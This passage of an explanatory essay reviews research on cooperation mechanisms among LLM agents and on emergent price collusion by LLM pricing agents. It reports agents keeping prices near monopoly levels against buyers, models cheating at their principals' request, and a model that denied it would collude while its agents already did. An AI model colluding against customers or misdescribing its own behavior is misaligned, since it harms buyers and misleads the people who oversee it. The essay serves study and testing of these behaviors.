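A designer can change the game, rather than what agents value, so that cooperation is in the agents' interest. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways to do this.

Repetition lets players retaliate because they meet again. With reputation, partners change each round, but each player sees a record of what its new partner did before. The fuller version of this record also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

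With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator might announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets 2 points if the other does too, and never gets less than it would have by defecting itself.

Contracts transfer points between players depending on their actions. If a lone defector has to give the cooperator 1.5 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

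The table shows how far average payoffs moved from full defection (0%) toward full cooperation (100%) across the four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the selection step for reputation, because payoffs there depend on the whole group of players.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not run |
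| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not run |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

A calculation shows why selection can favor cooperation in a repeated game. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. In a population where some agents play grim trigger and the rest always defect, two grim-trigger players earn 10 points each when they meet. When a grim-trigger player meets a defector, it earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. If y is the share of grim-trigger players, those players average 4 + 6y points and defectors average 5 + 2y, so grim trigger earns more when y is above 1/4.

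Below a quarter, selection drives out the cooperators, as it does in the one-shot game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of their mechanisms (for reputation, the version with the fuller record) can sustain cooperation among selfish players, but they note that universal defection is still an equilibrium.

### Whether mechanisms can replace norms

These results show that agents can cooperate extensively without any moral motive. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, and their principals didn't have to give anything up. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating alignment as a problem of designing institutions rather than preferences, with an outside system that monitors agents and enforces published penalties.

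But a trained norm may be what first gets a population above the one-quarter threshold. A norm also works where there is no mechanism. Two agents that trade only once can't rely on repetition, and they may not have a mediator they both trust or a court that will enforce a small contract. Reputation is the mechanism best suited to strangers, but it was the least effective one tested. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

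Norms and mechanisms therefore look more like complements than substitutes. A business can use contracts for large, foreseeable transactions and rely on a norm of honesty for the rest, where writing and enforcing a contract would cost more than it saved. Neither is enough if participants benefit by harming outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also support collusion.

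### When sellers cooperate against buyers

Sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense, as the drinks cartel in *Vending-Bench* did. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether pricing agents would collude without being asked to. In their main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

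Both prompts told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One repeated that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The one-shot Nash equilibrium price was about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Prices were generally above the Nash price with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the prompt that mentioned undercutting, and were higher with the other prompt, where total profits came close to the monopoly level.

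Under Fish and colleagues' demand formula, moving from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price would earn the two firms about 23 more per period in total, while buyers would lose about 39 by the standard measure of consumer surplus. An agent that cared equally about both firms' profits would therefore prefer the equilibrium price only if it valued buyers' money at more than about 0.6 times the firms' profits. A norm of being kind to the other player would make matters worse if the agent counted its competitor, but not its customers, as a player.

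The agents seem to have kept prices high at least partly to protect their own profits. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 0.04 on average. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why they had opposite effects.

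When agents with the two prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more, much like a defector matched with a cooperator. Each firm would therefore have a reason to prefer the undercutting agent. In this case, the pressure that drives out cooperators would help the public by lowering prices.

Newer models can show the same tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profitability. The average price rose to 1.79, about 70% of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level, while average profit rose only about 43% of the way. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different kind of market, in which model-run firms chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms divided the market between them, again without instructions to collude.

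The effect depends heavily on who is competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how far ahead the prompts told DeepSeek-R1 agents to maximize profit, what data the agents saw and how many sellers competed.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
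| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32B and 14B) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Buyers in a market with many different sellers may therefore be fairly safe. A market with two or three sellers who use similar agents is more worrying, especially since the sellers may not know there is a problem. Fish and colleagues point out that merchants could all act in good faith and still have agents that price as if they were colluding.

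### Stating the limits in the prompt

A principal can state both the objective and its limits, for example by telling an agent to maximize profit without lying, coordinating prices or spending more than $20 a day on goodwill refunds. This makes the trade-off explicit and lets the principal decide how much generosity to pay for. It also answers the complaint that a model's norms override the principal's objective without the principal's knowledge. Anthropic publishes its general intentions for Claude, but they don't tell an operator how many discounts Claude will give.

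Models don't always keep to such limits. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran Fish and colleagues' market with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model that colluded less to begin with. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to it, and adding another active seller that priced at random had the largest effect.

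Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference in markets where agents chose quantities. When an outside system enforced penalties instead, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. But Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. These studies used different models, markets and wording, so they don't show which kinds of ban work, but their mixed results mean a principal shouldn't assume that a ban will work without testing it.

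Even telling agents to prefer earlier profits can fail to change their prices. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents priced competitively, but when Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents this instruction, the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 without it). The agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

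### Letting instructions override norms

Another remedy is to let legitimate instructions override a norm. An agent might be generous to customers by default but stop giving discounts when the shop owner tells it to. The norm then protects the owner in situations the instructions don't cover, and the owner can switch it off where it only costs money. This fits Anthropic's comparison with a good person who is good at their job, since an honest salesperson can refuse a discount but shouldn't lie about the product.

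The agent then has to judge which instructions are legitimate. In Anthropic's office shop, Claudius believed a customer's false claim about a company vote, and in the die-roll experiments many models cheated when their principals asked them to. Customers can exploit an agent that sets aside its norms for anyone who asks, while an agent that sets aside any norm for its principal no longer protects anyone else. Developers would have to distinguish norms that mainly affect the principal's money, such as generosity with refunds, from norms that protect third parties, such as honesty and fair competition.

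This remedy does little to prevent accidental collusion, which can happen without an illegitimate instruction. An agent may keep prices high just by following a request for long-run profit. Preventing this requires either a norm of considering buyers' interests or an outside mechanism that makes high prices unprofitable.

### Testing each new version

Neither approach is dependable unless someone rechecks it when the model changes. Developers may also change their goals. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude's constitution is "likely to change in important ways". Affonso designed his set of 38 games so that researchers could run it on new models. The most useful version for an operator would use the actual deployment prompt, because changing a single sentence can alter how a model plays.

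If a model cooperates about half the time, an operator needs roughly 400 independent games with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in the cooperation rate at the 5% significance level. Affonso had 72 final rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, which is enough to distinguish it clearly from a model that never cooperates but too few to detect a small change in the next release.

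Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for testing its behavior. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't lead a merchant to collude and that collusive pricing was illegal and unethical in many places, but their GPT-4 agents had already priced above the competitive level for months of simulated trading. Behavioral tests can be inexpensive, as Garra's full set of pricing experiments cost about $100 in model fees.
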